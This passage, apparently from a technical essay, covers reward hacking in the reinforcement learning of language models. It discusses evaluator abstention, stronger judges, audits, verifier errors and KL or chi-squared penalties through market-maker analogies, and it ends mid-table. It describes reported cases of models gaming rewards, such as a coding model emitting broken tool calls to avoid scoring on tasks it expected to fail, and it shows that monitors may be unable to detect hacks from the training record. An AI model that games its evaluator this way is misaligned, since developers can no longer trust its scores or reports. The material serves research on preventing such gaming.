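A market maker that cannot price an asset can withdraw its quotes until it learns more. Similarly, an evaluator can abstain from scoring an output it cannot judge reliably. An uncertainty penalty lowers the output's score, but abstention leaves the output without a score, so the developer has to decide how training should handle it.

### Chow's rule

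Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how a pattern-recognition system should trade errors against refusals. Under the resulting rule, as stated in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the system abstains when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.2 for abstaining, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. *Learning with Rejection* gives examples of what the penalty for abstaining might represent, such as the cost of another medical test or of passing a caller to a human. In training, it could be the cost of an audit, a check that reveals an output's gold reward.

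The rule depends on accurate confidence estimates. Developers can check these on the base policy's outputs, but training then changes the outputs. Suppose an evaluator is 95% sure of each of 100 answers that it accepts from the base policy, and is right about 95 of them. The answers come from two problems that come up equally often:

| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 94 | 1 |
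| Wrong answers | 1 | 4 |

If training raises acceptance to nearly 100% on both coding problems, as in the earlier example, correct answers will make up 99% of those accepted on the easy problem, 20% on the hard one and 59% overall. The evaluator still assigns each accepted answer a 95% probability of being correct, so under Chow's rule it keeps accepting them. The expected loss from accepting is now 0.41, about twice the loss from abstaining.

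A higher threshold would not help unless it were above 95%. It would also stop the policy from earning reward on low-confidence outputs, so the policy could exploit only the evaluator's confident mistakes.

### What training does with an unscored output

An output has a gold reward even when nobody scores it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The task has not changed, and the supervisor would give the same rewards if present. But the training algorithm needs either a number or an instruction to skip the output.

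Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn −1, and the evaluator abstains on anything it cannot read. The policy can make a serious attempt or write something unreadable. Its attempts succeed 20% of the time on a hard problem and 80% of the time on an easy one, so they earn −0.6 and 0.6 on average. The table shows how much better or worse an unreadable answer does than an attempt:

| Treatment of unscored answers | Hard problem | Easy problem |
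|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Average score of other answers to the same problem | 0 | 0 |
| Dropped, with scores compared within each problem | 0 | 0 |
| Dropped, with scores compared across both problems | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Sent to a judge, who scores them −1 | −0.4 | −1.6 |

If correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn −1 and unscored answers earn 0, a policy earns more on average by being unreadable whenever an attempt would succeed less than half the time. *TIAR* (2026) derives the same threshold for models that may decline to answer a question. If wrong answers earned 0 instead of −1, an unscored answer would earn the same as a wrong one, and being unreadable would never earn more on average than attempting an answer.

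The effect of dropping an answer depends on the baseline. When each problem has its own baseline, attempts at a problem match it on average by definition, so the policy gains nothing by avoiding them. But if all problems share one baseline, attempts at a hard problem fall below it, and training makes them rarer. Unreadable answers then take their place, even though they never earned any reward.

This kind of avoidance has happened in a commercial product. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and the developers originally discarded examples with broken calls. The model learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls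 as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written, and it would have edited less and less if the reward had not been changed.

Composer avoided being scored when it expected to fail, but leaving outputs unscored can also lead a policy that expects to succeed to seek scoring, even at a penalty. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) simulates a robot that gains a point for watering a dry plant and loses one for watering a wet plant. The robot sees these rewards only if it requests monitoring, which deducts 0.2 points per step. The best plan is to learn the task and then stop requesting monitoring. When the researchers treated unseen rewards as zero, the robot requested monitoring all the time. When they dropped those steps instead,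 it requested monitoring whenever it watered a plant.

The robot did learn the best plan when a separate model, trained on the observed rewards, filled in the missing ones. But such a model can extrapolate wrongly to unfamiliar situations, which is the problem abstention was meant to avoid.

The same question arises in language-model training when a response reaches a length limit before it finishes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the evidence and reports that penalizing these responses adds noise to the reward. Leaving them out of training helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

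### Asking a stronger judge

Passing the output to someone who can judge it is the most informative treatment. It is also the only one in the table that could distinguish an original proof from gibberish when the evaluator can follow neither.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a small reward model to compare two responses and estimate its own uncertainty. They sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The uncertainty estimate measures how unfamiliar a pair is, not how closely matched the responses are. A stronger judge can help with unfamiliar responses, but probably not when people disagree about which response is better.

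On RM-Bench, a difficult test for reward models, the small model alone chose the better response 68.0% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 alone did so 88.1% of the time. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised the small model's accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when the same number of pairs were chosen at random. The uncertain pairs also took longer to judge, so the whole test took about 3,000 seconds with them and 2,600 with the random ones.

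The benefit was smaller in training. Policies trained with the small reward model alone had a win rate of 28.1% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests. Sending the judge the most uncertain 18% of pairs raised this to 29.8%, while sending it a similar number of random pairs gave 28.5%. The uncertainty estimate therefore finds many of the reward model's mistakes, but it misses those made with low uncertainty, which never reach the judge.

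In *Audit-First VAPO*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) let the system abstain from learning. It can accept each proposed policy update, check it with a second verifier, or abstain. It also abstains if the two verifiers disagree. The researchers tested many versions of this rule on examples with known answers. They chose the one that accepted the most updates while keeping the share of those in the wrong direction below 8%, with a margin for chance. If no version qualifies, the system abstains from every update.

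They trained a language model with 0.8 billion parameters on grade-school math problems, with three runs per method:

| Method | Updates accepted | Accepted updates in the wrong direction | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 100% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Random abstention | 41% | 9.6% | 69.8% |
| Simple threshold | 38% | 12.4% | 72.7% |
| Threshold checked against known answers | 32% | 7.5% | 73.2% |
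| Checked threshold plus second verifier when unsure | 41% | 7.0% | 74.1% |
| Second verifier always | 74% | 6.7% | 73.5% |

The simple threshold used signals such as the verifier's confidence without checking them against known answers. The updates it accepted were wrong more often than those accepted at random, as would happen if the verifier were confident in its mistakes. The model trained with this threshold was still more accurate than the one trained without abstention, so the error rate does not fully explain the final results. The differences in accuracy are also small given that there were only three runs.

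A threshold that works on one task may fail on another. When Hu and colleagues applied their threshold to a different set of math problems, 10.7% of accepted updates were wrong. After they recalibrated it using known answers from the new set, the rate fell to 7.4%. A dealer faces the same problem when the share of informed traders changes, but it can detect the change from its losses.

### When hacks crowd out correct answers

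To abstain, an evaluator needs some sign that a score may be wrong. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Christian Moya, Elliott Thornley and Guang Lin studied what happens without such a sign. Their verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. The hacked share, q, is the fraction of accepted answers that are hacks.

A policy can improve even as hacks make up a growing share of the answers the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts 60% of answers and 20% of those are hacks, 48% of all answers are correct. If acceptance rises to 80% and the hacked share to 30%, 56% are correct. But if the hacked share rises to 50%, only 40% are correct. Correctness falls when the hacked share grows enough to outweigh the gain from higher acceptance.

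Whether the hacked share grows depends on how changes to the policy's parameters affect different kinds of answer. For correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, let c, h and r be the directions of change that raise the logarithm of each group's probability fastest. Moya and colleagues proved that if training follows the exact gradient of the verifier's reward, the hacked share grows when

(h − c)·(c − r) + q|h − c|² > 0.

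The first term, leakage, is positive if moving the policy from rejected answers toward correct ones also moves it from correct answers toward hacks. The other term, hack bias, is never negative, and it increases with the hacked share because hacks then supply more of the reward.

In their simplest experiment, answers differ mainly in two features. One averages 1 for all accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. The other could be length, measured from some typical value. It averages 1 for hacks and −1 for correct answers. If m is its average for rejected answers, leakage is −2(1 + m) and hack bias is 4q at the start of training. With a hacked share of 30%, the results were:

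| Length of rejected answers (m) | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | +1 | 1.2 | +2.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| −0.5 | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Rose throughout |

If rejected answers are very short, training favors longer answers, including hacks, but if they are fairly long, it favors shorter answers, which are more often correct. Every row has the same verifier and the same initial share of hacks, so a developer could not predict the outcome from the verifier's error rate alone.

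At m = −0.5, the formula predicts that the hacked share will grow from the start if it begins above 25%. In the experiment, correctness rose throughout when the hacked share began at 10%, and fell throughout when it began at 50%.

This also qualifies the earlier example, in which a valid proof stayed three times as likely as a flawed one. The best policy under a KL penalty preserves that ratio, but gradient training without the penalty may not. For a prompt with one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, each with its own logit, such training increases the hacked share whenever the hack starts out more common than the correct answer.

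### What the verifier's scores cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues proved that a developer who studies the training record is not guaranteed to notice this, even if the record of prompts, answers, verdicts, parameters and gradients is complete.

Suppose a verifier accepts two answers, X and Y, one correct and the other a hack. The verifier gives the same verdicts whichever answer is the hack, so training makes the same updates and leaves the same record. A monitor that uses only this record and labels Y as the hack will be wrong if the hack is X. Guessing at random does not help, because the monitor's chances of error in the two cases always add up to 100%.

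X and Y could also both be correct. The record would again be the same, so the monitor would be exactly as likely to raise an alarm as if there were a hack. It therefore cannot reliably detect whether there is any hack at all.

The same argument applies to training rules meant to fix the problem. A rule that makes Y rarer without making X rarer makes the hack rarer in the world where Y is the hack, but it also makes the correct answer rarer in the world where Y is correct. No rule based only on the record can therefore guarantee fewer hacks without the risk of losing correct answers. This includes rules that penalize the policy for changing too much.

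These proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every possible assignment of correct and wrong answers, but they do not show that every monitor will fail. Someone who reads Y and knows arithmetic may see that it is wrong, and another evaluator may have learned something the verifier lacks. In both cases, the information comes from outside the record.

A dealer gets evidence of an asset's value from informed traders' orders. The verifier gets no such evidence from a policy that learns only from scores, because the policy produces X and Y equally readily whichever is correct. The dealer also eventually finds out what the asset was worth, when a company reports its earnings or the price moves, whereas a wrong answer that the verifier accepts can go unnoticed indefinitely.

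Some training provides later evidence of an output's value. Cursor's developers can see whether users keep Composer's edits or send a dissatisfied reply, and Jackson and colleagues treat attempted hacks as bug reports. But users can miss mistakes, and their responses may not reveal the value of a long task for hours.

### Buying the answer with audits

When the missing information is not otherwise available, developers can obtain it by auditing accepted answers. Moya and colleagues designed a correction that uses these audits to estimate which change to the policy would make hacks more common, then adds the opposite change to each update.

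Hacks and correct answers depend on many of the same parameters, so pushing against hacks can also suppress correct answers. To prevent this, the method removes any part of the push that would change how fast acceptance grows. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so if the remaining push reduces accepted hacks, accepted correct answers increase by the same amount.

The guarantee requires the push to outweigh the verifier's pressure toward hacks. If the audits cover all the hacks that the policy produces and the correction stays effective throughout training, the hacked share eventually falls to at most about

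D/(4λκ).

D is an upper limit on the pressure toward hacks, λ is the strength of the push, and κ measures how effectively the push acts on hacks. With D and κ fixed, doubling λ halves the resulting limit.

Developers can audit a random sample of accepted answers instead of every answer. If they audit a quarter of them and count each hack they find four times, their estimate of the total number of hacks is right on average, although noisier. In small simulations with a neural network, many hacks remained after a few audits, while broad coverage nearly eliminated them.

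The researchers also tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each task gave the model six digits and a rule for replacing each with two others. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the 12-digit answer. The prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right but whose first ten contained mistakes, so copying the hint was a hack. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had taught the model both to solve the task and to copy the hint. Each run then used 320 answers, and the results below are averages of five runs:

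| Training | Correct answers | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier only | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Audits of every accepted answer | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Audits of half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Audits of a quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. The simpler correction, which left in the part that affects acceptance, finished just as well, with 98.4% correct under full auditing. The full method was faster, reaching 85.0% correct on a separate set of prompts after five of the 20 rounds, compared with 65.6% for the simpler correction.

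This is strong evidence that a few accurate labels can reverse a common hack, but the conditions were favorable. The model could already solve the task, the audits were never wrong, and the hack was easy to find. If only one accepted answer in 1,000 were a hack, 72 random audits would have a 7% chance of finding one. Auditing a difficult proof or a large software project might take far more work than checking 12 digits, and the auditor could make mistakes.

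### The cost of abstaining

An evaluator that abstains whenever it is unsure gives the policy the least training signal on the tasks that are hardest to judge. If it abstains on every response to a prompt and those responses are dropped, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Giving them all the same reward has the same effect in group-normalized training, because a group with equal rewards produces no gradient, as *Checking the Checkers* points out. Training on other prompts may still change how the policy responds to this one, since the parameters are shared, but the developer has no scores to show whether the responses have improved.

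Abstention can also stop the evaluator from improving, just as a dealer learns nothing from a closed market. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a similar problem for systems that decide whether to act on a language model's answer. Such a system relaxes its threshold only when it has enough evidence that doing so is safe. If it checks only the answers it acted on, it never collects evidence about the ones it rejected, so the threshold cannot move.

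Checking a random sample of all answers, including those the system turned down, avoids the trap. If the system checks one in ten, its error guarantee still holds, but the upper limit on the expected wait before it can relax the threshold can be up to ten times as high. A developer could also pay to audit some outputs that the evaluator refused to score, much as Glosten and Milgrom's dealer might accept some losing trades to learn from them.

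## What does a KL cost protect against?

Uncertainty penalties and abstention depend on how reliable the evaluator is for a particular output. A KL cost penalizes the policy for moving away from the base policy, whatever it moves toward and however reliable the evaluator is there. The closest thing in a market would be a fee that rises with the size of an order, which noise traders and informed traders would both pay.

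A KL cost mainly protects against outputs that the base policy hardly ever produces. If the trained policy always gives an answer that the base policy gave one time in 20, the KL divergence is 3.0 nats, whether the answer is a correct proof or a hack. If the base policy gave that answer one time in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats. A KL cost therefore protects much less against a hack that the base policy already uses now and then, and a more capable base policy may use such hacks more often.

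### The bell-curve case

Suppose gold reward and error are independent under the base policy, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Under a KL penalty, the factor e^(score/β) that reweights each output then splits into e^(gold/β) × e^(error/β), so training shifts the two bell curves separately.

Multiplying a bell curve with variance v by e^(x/β) raises its average by v/β and leaves its shape unchanged. Raising the average by m adds m²/(2v) nats of KL divergence. Gold reward and error each have variance 1, so at β = 1 each rises by 1 and adds half a nat. The proxy reward therefore rises by 2 for a total of 1 nat, and half of that rise is error. At β = 0.5, each rises by 2, for a total of 4 nats. In general, at a KL divergence of K nats, each rises by √K.

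As the penalty weakens, exploitation and gold reward both grow without limit. The penalty only determines how far training goes, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence. The penalty also rises with the square of the policy's shift, much as the insider's cost of moving the price in Kyle's model rises with the square of the order.

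A penalty and a budget have different effects when the evaluator gets worse. Let g and s be the standard deviations of gold reward and error. Then

with a penalty β: gold reward rises by g²/β, and error by s²/β

with a budget K: gold reward rises by g²√(2K/(g² + s²)), and error by s²√(2K/(g² + s²)).

With g = 1, a penalty of β = 1 and a budget of 1 nat give these results:

| Standard deviation of error | Penalty: gold gain | Penalty: exploitation | Penalty: nats spent | Budget: gold gain | Budget: exploitation |
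|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 8.5 | 0.34 | 5.5 |

Under the penalty, larger errors lead the policy to drift further, and exploitation quadruples each time the errors double. Exploitation grows more slowly under the budget, but some of the allowed drift goes toward exploiting errors instead of improving outputs. Some developers adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, which works like a budget.

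Randomizing the selection has the same effect as a penalty. *Privacy Without Regret* adds random noise to each score in best-of-n before picking the highest, originally to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. With noise from a Gumbel distribution of scale b, the result approaches the best policy under a KL penalty of β = b as n grows. If the errors follow a bell curve, exploitation then approaches s²/b, the same formula as above. With s = 1 and b = 1, it levels off at 1 point, while ordinary best-of-n has no ceiling. The noise also makes the best output less likely to be picked. If scores span 5 points and b is 1, the paper's guarantee on quality takes effect only after about 10,000 samples.

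### Why gold reward falls

Gold reward never falls in the example above. If gold reward and error are correlated but jointly normal, gold reward still can't rise and then fall. It changes by its covariance with proxy reward, divided by β. If the covariance is positive, gold reward keeps rising as the penalty weakens, and if it is negative, gold reward falls from the start. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured therefore requires the relationship between proxy and gold reward to change as the policy moves.

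Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. If gold reward and error are independent and light-tailed, and gold reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the average gold reward without limit.

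The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, so they suspect that gold reward fell in earlier experiments because it was not independent of the error. For example, outputs with large errors might have features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

Dependence can do harm even if the evaluator is right on average at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, gold reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For outputs with gold rewards between −1 and 1, the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. For all other outputs, the evaluator makes no errors. The table compares this with an evaluator that makes errors of the same typical size on every output:

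| Outputs selected | Average gold reward, errors on all outputs | Average gold reward, errors only on middling outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward above 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Proxy reward above 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Proxy reward above 3 | 0.81 | 0.34 |

The second evaluator is more accurate and gives better results under light selection. But chance errors no longer raise the scores of excellent outputs, so almost every score above 3 belongs to a middling output that the evaluator badly overrates. Under extreme selection, the average quality of the selected outputs doesn't grow without limit. It approaches 1, the top of the noisy range, not 0, the base policy's level, as Kwa and colleagues state.

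### When the errors have heavy tails

A KL cost can fail when the proxy reward's errors are heavy-tailed, even if they are independent of the gold reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that some policies can then reach arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy.

Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ under the base policy, for any x of at least 1. A new policy behaves like the base policy except that it produces outputs with very large errors more often:

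| Size of error | Base policy produces it | New policy produces it | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 time in a million | 10% of the time | 15 | 1.06 |
| Above 1,000 | 1 time in a billion | 1% of the time | 15 | 0.15 |
| Above 10,000 | 1 time in a trillion | 0.1% of the time | 15 | 0.02 |

The policy gets the same rise in each row, but its KL cost approaches zero because an output's rarity enters the KL divergence only through its logarithm. In the last row, the policy makes an output a billion times as likely but still produces it only once in a thousand outputs, so the logarithm of that increase is weighted by one thousandth. If errors followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, the same rise would require a KL divergence of 150 nats. Similarly, a dealer's fee on trading volume would do little to deter someone from making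 one small sale at a wildly wrong price.

Average gold reward hardly changes in this example because nearly all outputs are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although here it means only that optimization fails to improve gold reward. The result could be much worse if the rare outputs were dangerous.

Training might not find such a policy, since other policies also earn very high proxy rewards. Kwa and colleagues think it is likely to find one under a fixed KL budget. A policy that already hacks occasionally can raise its reward by making those hacks more extreme, and stay within the budget by giving up some of the quality of its other outputs. Limiting the range of the reward prevents this, and a program that awards only 0 or 1 does so automatically. But a limit can misrepresent the goal. For instance, a trading agent with bounded rewards would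 have no reason to keep a huge loss from growing.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using one model with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot. The scores were mostly close to a bell curve, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

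They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's texts, but the chatbot was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A KL cost is very effective against such gibberish. The search did not cover fluent text that a chatbot might plausibly write, and thousands of samples are too few to find errors that occur once in a billion outputs.

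### Charging more for rare outputs

The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to rare outputs than the KL divergence is. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, over outputs from the trained policy. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself over the same outputs and subtracts 1 (some papers then halve the result). An output that becomes 1,000 times as likely adds 6.9 to the first average and 1,000 to the second, each multiplied by the output's new probability. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.02 nats, but the chi-squared divergence rises from 10,000 to a million.

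It also puts a direct limit on exploitation:

exploitation ≤ (standard deviation of error under the base policy) × √(chi-squared divergence).

This bound follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, without assuming bell curves or independence. In the table of ten outputs, the errors have a standard deviation of 2.05 and best-of-16 has a chi-squared divergence of 5.9, so exploitation can be at most 5.0. The actual exploitation was 4.9.

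Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same idea to guarantee a minimum gold reward. Let r be the correlation between proxy and gold reward under the base policy, and measure each reward in its own standard deviations. If r is positive, then

gold gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)].

The ten-output evaluator has a correlation of 0.71. Converting the result back into points gives:

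| n | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed change in gold reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | +0.56 | +0.95 |
| 4 | 1.26 | +0.79 | +1.18 |
| 8 | 3.07 | +0.31 | +0.53 |
| 16 | 5.89 | −0.73 | −0.58 |

Among these values of n, the guarantee and the actual gold reward are both highest at n = 4. A developer who knew r could therefore have picked the best of these values without seeing any gold rewards for the selected outputs.

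Laidlaw and colleagues turn the guarantee into a training objective by subtracting a penalty from the proxy reward. The penalty is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, multiplied by the proxy's standard deviation and √(1 − r²), so it is stronger when the evaluator is less accurate. The developer has to estimate r by auditing a sample of the base policy's outputs, and a small sample can easily miss a rare, large error. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' framework.

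Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on the traffic, COVID and insulin simulations from Pan and colleagues, a chatbot task, and a simple game. In the game, a robot waters tomatoes but can also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered. Some penalties compared the policies' choices of action in each situation. Others also compared how often the policies reached each situation, or state. The table gives the median gold reward of five runs, using the best strength for each penalty:

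| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, states and actions | Chi-squared, states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
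| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that happened without one. Replacing KL with chi-squared usually made only a small difference, and on the chatbot task the difference was well within the variation between runs. Including states in the penalty mattered more in the insulin simulation. Giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes the distribution of actions, but the patient's glucose eventually reaches levels that almost never occur under the base policy.

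The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response, but they differ for agents that take many steps, so the choice between them may matter more as developers train language models on longer tasks. The researchers chose each penalty's strength using the gold reward, which developers would not normally have.

A chi-squared penalty also limits how much more likely any single output can become. If scores span a range of R, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply an output's probability by up to about e^(R/β). *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives a limit of roughly 1 + R/β for a penalty that combines chi-squared and KL. With R = 10 and β = 1, the limit is about 22,000 under KL alone and 11 under the combined penalty. Similarly, a dealer's quote is usually good for only a limited quantity, which limits the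 loss from one wrong price.

The number of samples needed to imitate each policy at the time of use differs in the same way. Huang and colleagues point out in their work on best-of-n that this number grows exponentially with R/β for the KL policy, but only roughly in proportion to R/β for the chi-squared policy.

An example from Huang, Zhan and colleagues shows when the limit helps. A base policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two unusual answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, once in 200 tries. The rest of the time it gives answers worth 0. Neither unusual answer happens to appear in the preference data, and the reward model ranks them in the wrong order.

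The base policy's average gold reward is about 0.26. A KL penalty at its best setting raises this to 0.42, and a chi-squared penalty at its best setting raises it to 0.49. Always giving the safe answer would earn 0.50. A KL penalty strong enough to keep the policy away from the bad answer also keeps it from fully adopting the safe one, whereas a chi-squared penalty can let the safe answer become twice as common while still keeping the bad one rare.

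The KL penalty discourages a good but unusual answer just as strongly whether or not the reward model has scored it correctly. This is a serious drawback for a developer who wants new kinds of proof that the base policy almost never writes.

### How much drift can the data support?

A developer with more preference data should be able to use a larger KL budget. Aouad and colleagues offer a rule for how much larger. Their upper limit on the improvement in gold reward, given earlier, grows with the square root of the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM), where K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that any given response suits the prompt.

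The proof has two parts, one for each of these quantities. The first part depends only on the KL budget. Raising the average of a bell curve by m standard deviations takes at least m²/2 nats. So however good the evaluator is, K nats can raise gold reward by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of gold reward. In the earlier bell-curve case, 1 nat could have raised gold reward by 1.41 points. The actual increase was only 1 point because half of the variance in the scores was error.

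The second part depends only on the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. In this model, the rewards of different responses are independent, so the data give no information about responses that were never compared. At best, a policy could find the best of the compared responses, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula allows for a fallback when none of the compared responses suits the prompt.

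For large budgets and datasets, a policy can achieve at least about 71% of the upper limit. With M comparisons, a developer can compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which ranks them completely. The policy then picks the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt, or the best of a smaller random group if the budget is tight. Noisy labels do not change the result in the long run, because each response takes part in many comparisons.

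Aouad and colleagues therefore advise developers to let the KL budget grow with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is a simplified measure of how well data from one prompt generalizes to another. If p is 1%, 100,000 comparisons support about 7.6 nats and a million support about 9.9, so each tenfold increase in data adds only about 2.3 nats. The advice is less useful for choosing the first budget, because nobody knows the value of p. If p were 0.01%, 100,000 comparisons would support only 3.0 nats.

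Their experiments, described earlier, used 1,000 prompts on coding, mathematics and other topics from a public chatbot dataset. For each prompt, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 600 responses, which they paired into 300 comparisons. They trained each proxy on growing numbers of prompts, then used it to select among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

The experiments used both best-of-n and a reweighting of the responses that imitates training under a KL penalty. Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method, √(log M) accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the highest gold reward. The fits were loosest with noisy labels, where about a third of the preferences were reversed at random, and log M fit about as well there. The gold rewards on individual prompts did not follow bell curves exactly, so the pattern seems to hold even when the data depart somewhat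 from the theory.

These fits describe the peak gold reward, not the KL divergence at which the policy reaches it, so they do not directly test the advice about budgets. The theorem also does not predict that gold reward falls beyond the recommended budget. In the proof, the proxy equals the expected gold reward given the comparisons, like a dealer's break-even price, so extra drift has no benefit but does no harm. A real reward model can be wrong in ways that make extra drift harmful, and then the best budget could be smaller than the recommended one.

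### Training without a KL cost

Laidlaw and colleagues described the KL penalty as standard practice for training on human preferences, and Aouad and colleagues still called a limit on divergence the consensus recipe in 2026. But several recipes for training reasoning models dropped the penalty in 2025. It is hard to tell how common the penalty is now because leading developers rarely publish their full training settings.

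Developers have good reasons to drop the KL penalty when a program checks the answers. A learned reward model becomes less reliable on text unlike its training data, but a program that compares final answers does not. Developers also want a reasoning model to write long chains of reasoning that the base policy would rarely produce, and a KL penalty lowers the reward for writing them.

Recipes without a KL penalty commonly keep another safeguard, called clipping. Within each update, the algorithm stops rewarding further change in a token's probability once it has moved by more than a set proportion, often around 20%. This keeps each update close to the policy that generated the data, but it does not limit total drift. If a token's probability rose by 20% in each of 25 updates, it could go from 1% to 95%. Clipping therefore makes training more stable but does not replace the KL penalty's protection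 against exploitation.

The two coding problems from earlier show what that protection could be worth. Nearly all of the base policy's passes are honest on the easy problem, but five in six are hacks on the hard one. The best policy under each KL penalty gives these results, averaged over both problems:

| KL penalty | Honest passes | Hacks | Hacks as a share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, before training | 26% | 3% | 11% |
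| β = 1 | 37% | 7% | 16% |
| β = 0.5 | 46% | 14% | 24% |
| β = 0.2 | 56% | 39% | 41% |
| None | 57% | 43% | 43% |

As before, the ratio of hacks to honest passes on each problem stays the same. But as the penalty weakens, a growing share of the extra passes comes from the hard problem. Going from β = 0.5 to no penalty adds 11 points of honest passes and 28 points of hacks.

Whether that is worth doing depends on how bad a hack is compared with a failed attempt. If a hack is no worse than failing, gold reward rises with each row of the table, and the developer should drop the penalty. If a hack does as much harm as an honest pass does good, the net benefit is 32 points at β = 0.5 and less than half that with no penalty.

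## Does updating the evaluator stop the exploitation?

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can move toward a reward model's mistakes, but it doesn't correct them. A dealer can correct a wrong price after a few bad trades, and this is usually the dealer's strongest defense. Developers can do something similar by labeling the trained policy's outputs and refitting the reward model. This often helps, but it requires accurate new labels, and under some conditions repeated refitting moves the policy further from the intended behavior.

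### How a dealer learns from trades

In Glosten and Milgrom's 0-or-1 market with 20% informed traders, the dealer first bids 0.40 and asks 0.60. A trader is 1.5 times as likely to buy if the asset is worth 1 as if it is worth 0, so each purchase multiplies the odds that it is worth 1 by 1.5. The break-even bid and ask rise to 0.50 and 0.69 after one purchase, and to 0.60 and 0.77 after two. A sale cancels the effect of one purchase.

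*A Learning Market-Maker in the Glosten-Milgrom Model* (Das, 2005) extends this method to a share whose value can be any number of cents and occasionally jumps. The dealer keeps a probability for every possible value. A purchase makes values above the ask more probable, and a sale does the same for values below the bid. If a trader does neither, the dealer learns that the value probably lies between the quotes. In simulations, the value jumped about once in 1,000 periods, typically by about 50 cents. The spread widened sharply after each jump and narrowed again within about 30 trades, even when the jumps were twice as large.

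This dealer knew when the value had jumped, but not how far or in which direction. Das also tested a dealer who had to infer the jumps. That dealer started again with a wide range of possible values whenever the last ten periods contained five more purchases than sales, or the reverse. Both dealers added a cent to each side of their break-even quotes:

| | Dealer knows when the value jumps | Dealer has to infer it |
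|---|---|---|
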